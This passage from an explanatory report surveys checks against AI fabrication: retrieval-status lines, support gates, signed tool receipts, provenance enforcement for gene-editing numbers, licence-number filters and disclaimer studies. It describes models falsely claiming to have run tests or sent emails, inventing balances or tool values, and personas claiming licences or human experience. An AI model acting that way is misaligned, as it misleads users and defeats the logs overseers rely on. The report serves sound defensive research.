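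Native function calling is more reliable. The developer trains the model to write its tool requests in a dedicated format and then end its turn. The harness returns the result in a type of message reserved for tools. In Gurram's experiment, Qwen2.5-14B used its tools much more often with such a format.

Neither method prevents a model from falsely writing that it ran tests, or from making up a value when a real tool call returns nothing.

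### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues compared instructions for handling that last problem, using the same 688 questions whose tools returned unusable data.

| Instruction to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's value | 14.1% |
| The same, plus check that the tool returned the information | 6.5% |
| Check that the tool returned the information, with no instruction to rely on its value | 4.5% |
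| Base the answer on the tool's value, but first state whether retrieval succeeded | 0.9% |

The most effective instruction makes the model begin its response with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". Compared with the original instruction, it improved the response to 92 questions and worsened one. It also helped when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

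Sethi and colleagues attribute this to the named failure state, which gives the model something acceptable to write instead of an answer. That is plausible, but the instruction also lists what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or a redacted value, and requires the model to decide whether the result is a failure before it answers. The experiment does not separate these effects. Because every tool in the experiment failed, it also does not show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject a good result.

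Software can also use the status line. At least 99.7% of the responses marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of the responses that omitted the line contained a fabrication. A harness could therefore hold back any response that lacks the line.

It could also make silent failures explicit by converting empty results into error messages, which takes a few lines of ordinary code. This should prevent many fabrications, because the model almost always reported the failure when the tool returned an error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this change but did not test it.

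Another option is to block answers that have little support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, calculates a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three attempts that agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. The software blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A model that invents the same answer every time would have A = 1, P = 1 and C = 0, so S would be 0.33 and the answer would pass.

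In a 50-question test, this gate added nothing for GPT-4o, which gave no unsupported answers when told to abstain, though it declined one of the ten answerable questions. The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5, which followed instructions poorly. When told to abstain, GPT-3.5 did so on 62 of 100 questions with no supporting text, while the gate blocked its answers to all 100.

### Comparing the answer with the log

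A harness can also check the model's claims about its tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one that writes a receipt for every call, recording the tool, the time, the number of results and key facts such as names and prices. The harness signs each receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access, so the model cannot forge one. If the model reports five emails and the receipt shows three, the harness flags the claim. It can also catch a false claim to have read a web page, because there is no receipt for opening the page.

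Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial responses, two thirds of which contained a planted error. The program caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Real fabrications are probably harder to catch. The planted tool calls had identification numbers that were missing from the log, but a model that writes "I ran the tests" gives no number to look up.

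*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that looks for claims of completed actions, such as having sent an email, and searches signed receipts for a matching successful call. In 60 runs with two live models, it caught 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. An operator who blocked every flagged reply would lose more than a third of the sound ones. The program also covers only calls that pass through it, so it cannot confirm work that an agent did by another route.

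### Requiring a source for every number

Provenance enforcement requires every reported number to match a logged tool call. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) applies it to a system for planning where and how to insert genes into the human genome. Each tool returns a value with a record of its source, and the program prevents later steps from changing either by ordinary means. If a question is outside a tool's scope, the tool returns "unknown" instead of a number.

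The researchers gave three models 40 planning goals. Each goal required six quantities that only a tool could compute, such as the expected number of insertions in the wrong place, for a total of 240 quantities.

| Condition and measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, ordinary prompt: fabricated | 98.8% | 100% | 97.1% |
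| No tools, told not to fabricate: fabricated | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Tools with enforced provenance: fabricated | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools with enforced provenance: number or explicit "unknown" obtained from a tool | 81% | 84% | 27% |

The rates in the top row are high partly because the prompt told the models to fill in all six values. Telling them not to fabricate worked almost as well as enforcement, but Ali and colleagues argue that it guarantees nothing. Zero fabrications in 240 values is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.6%. The six values in a plan tend to be right or wrong together, so it is fairer to count plans. By the same calculation, zero in 40 plans is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%.

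The experiment does not show how much of the final improvement came from enforcement, because the models had no tools in the other two conditions and access to tools might have been enough by itself. Enforcement also doesn't make a weak model capable. The small Qwen model invented nothing but obtained only about a quarter of what it needed.

A number with a logged source can still be inaccurate. One tool in the system predicts how active an inserted gene will be. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with measurements when it used the most detailed data, but about 0.16 when it used the data the system supplies by default. Both kinds of prediction have a valid source. The system marks the weaker kind as unvalidated, but this warning is useful only if the final answer includes it.

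### One empty result, with and without checks

Suppose a user asks an agent for a bank account balance. The agent calls the right tool, which returns the status "ok", no data and the message "Query executed, no rows returned".

If a tool returns no balance, a harness without checks adds the result to the conversation and asks the model to continue. The model will usually say that it found no balance, but it may instead treat the missing value as zero or invent a figure such as $4,182.30. The harness sends the reply to the user, who has no reason to doubt it.

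A harness with the checks described above has three chances to prevent this:

1. Before the model sees the result, ordinary code looks for a number in the balance field. It finds none and changes the status from "ok" to "error: no balance returned".
2. The prompt requires the model to state whether retrieval succeeded. The model writes FAILED and explains that the service returned no balance.
3. If the model writes $4,182.30 anyway, the harness searches the log for that figure. It finds no match, withholds the reply and tells the user that the lookup failed.

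These three checks would still miss some errors. If the bank's service returned last month's balance without marking it as old, the figure would match the log and pass. Exact matching can also block correct answers. If the user asked for the total of two accounts, the sum would appear in neither tool result, so the agent would need to add the balances with a calculator whose output is logged.

### Licences and personal histories

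Operators have fewer ways to check a character's credentials, but they control the software that displays its messages. The simplest measure is to filter out anything resembling a licence number. Emilie's PS306189 is two letters followed by six digits, a pattern a program can easily recognise near the word "licence". Blocking the number would be safer than looking it up in a register, because an invented number might belong to a real doctor. The filter would not remove the character's claims about its medical school and years of practice.

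An operator can also have the character drop its role when a user sincerely asks about its qualifications. An instruction alone is not enough. When the instructions in Diep's experiment told the model to answer honestly about its true nature, a third of the neurosurgeon persona's answers still did not acknowledge being an AI. A more dependable design would detect questions about credentials and send a fixed reply, such as "This is an AI character and it holds no licence". It would sometimes interrupt a story, because software cannot reliably tell who is asking in earnest. No one appears to have published a test of either the detection or the fixed reply.

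Most claims of human experience can't be checked against a record. A claim like o3's about running code on its own laptop can be, if all of the assistant's code runs through the harness, because the log shows whether any code ran.

### What notices and warnings change

Operators can also display a permanent notice that the character is an AI, but an experiment with persuasive chatbots suggests that this changes little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third also saw the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions, including one to hide that aim.

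Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with the label. When people also knew the chatbot's purpose, opinions moved by 6.3 points. Of those who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it, so overlooking it does not explain why it failed to reduce the shift. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they were talking to an AI.

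The experiment measured opinions about policy, not belief in a character's qualifications, but the explanation may apply to both. Someone chatting with Emilie may know that it is a program and still think that a regulator has approved it. That person would learn something new from a notice that the character has no licence and makes up its qualifications, but might not from "this is an AI".

General warnings about errors have modest effects. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. A permanent disclaimer made them less likely to accept wrong advice in some versions of the task, but it generally did not make them better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of had similar results. Warnings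 also had mixed results in the Boston University experiment with students.

The position of a warning may not matter much either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all, and found no significant difference in how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question did not measure influence well. Some participants said a disclaimer made the AI seem more honest, which larger studies could test.

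### Matching checks to fabrications

| Kind of fabrication | Best-supported check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Look it up in several databases, then have a person examine anything flagged | Many false alarms, and no protection against real papers that do not support the claim |
| Invented tool result | Require the model to state whether retrieval succeeded, and compare its answer with the tool log | Wrong or outdated values from real tool calls, and false alarms when checking claims in ordinary prose |
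| Invented credential | Instruct the character specifically to answer honestly about being an AI | About a third of answers still did not acknowledge it in the one large test, and filters for licence numbers are untested |
| Invented human experience | The same instruction, plus the tool log for claims about running code | No record to compare most other claims with |
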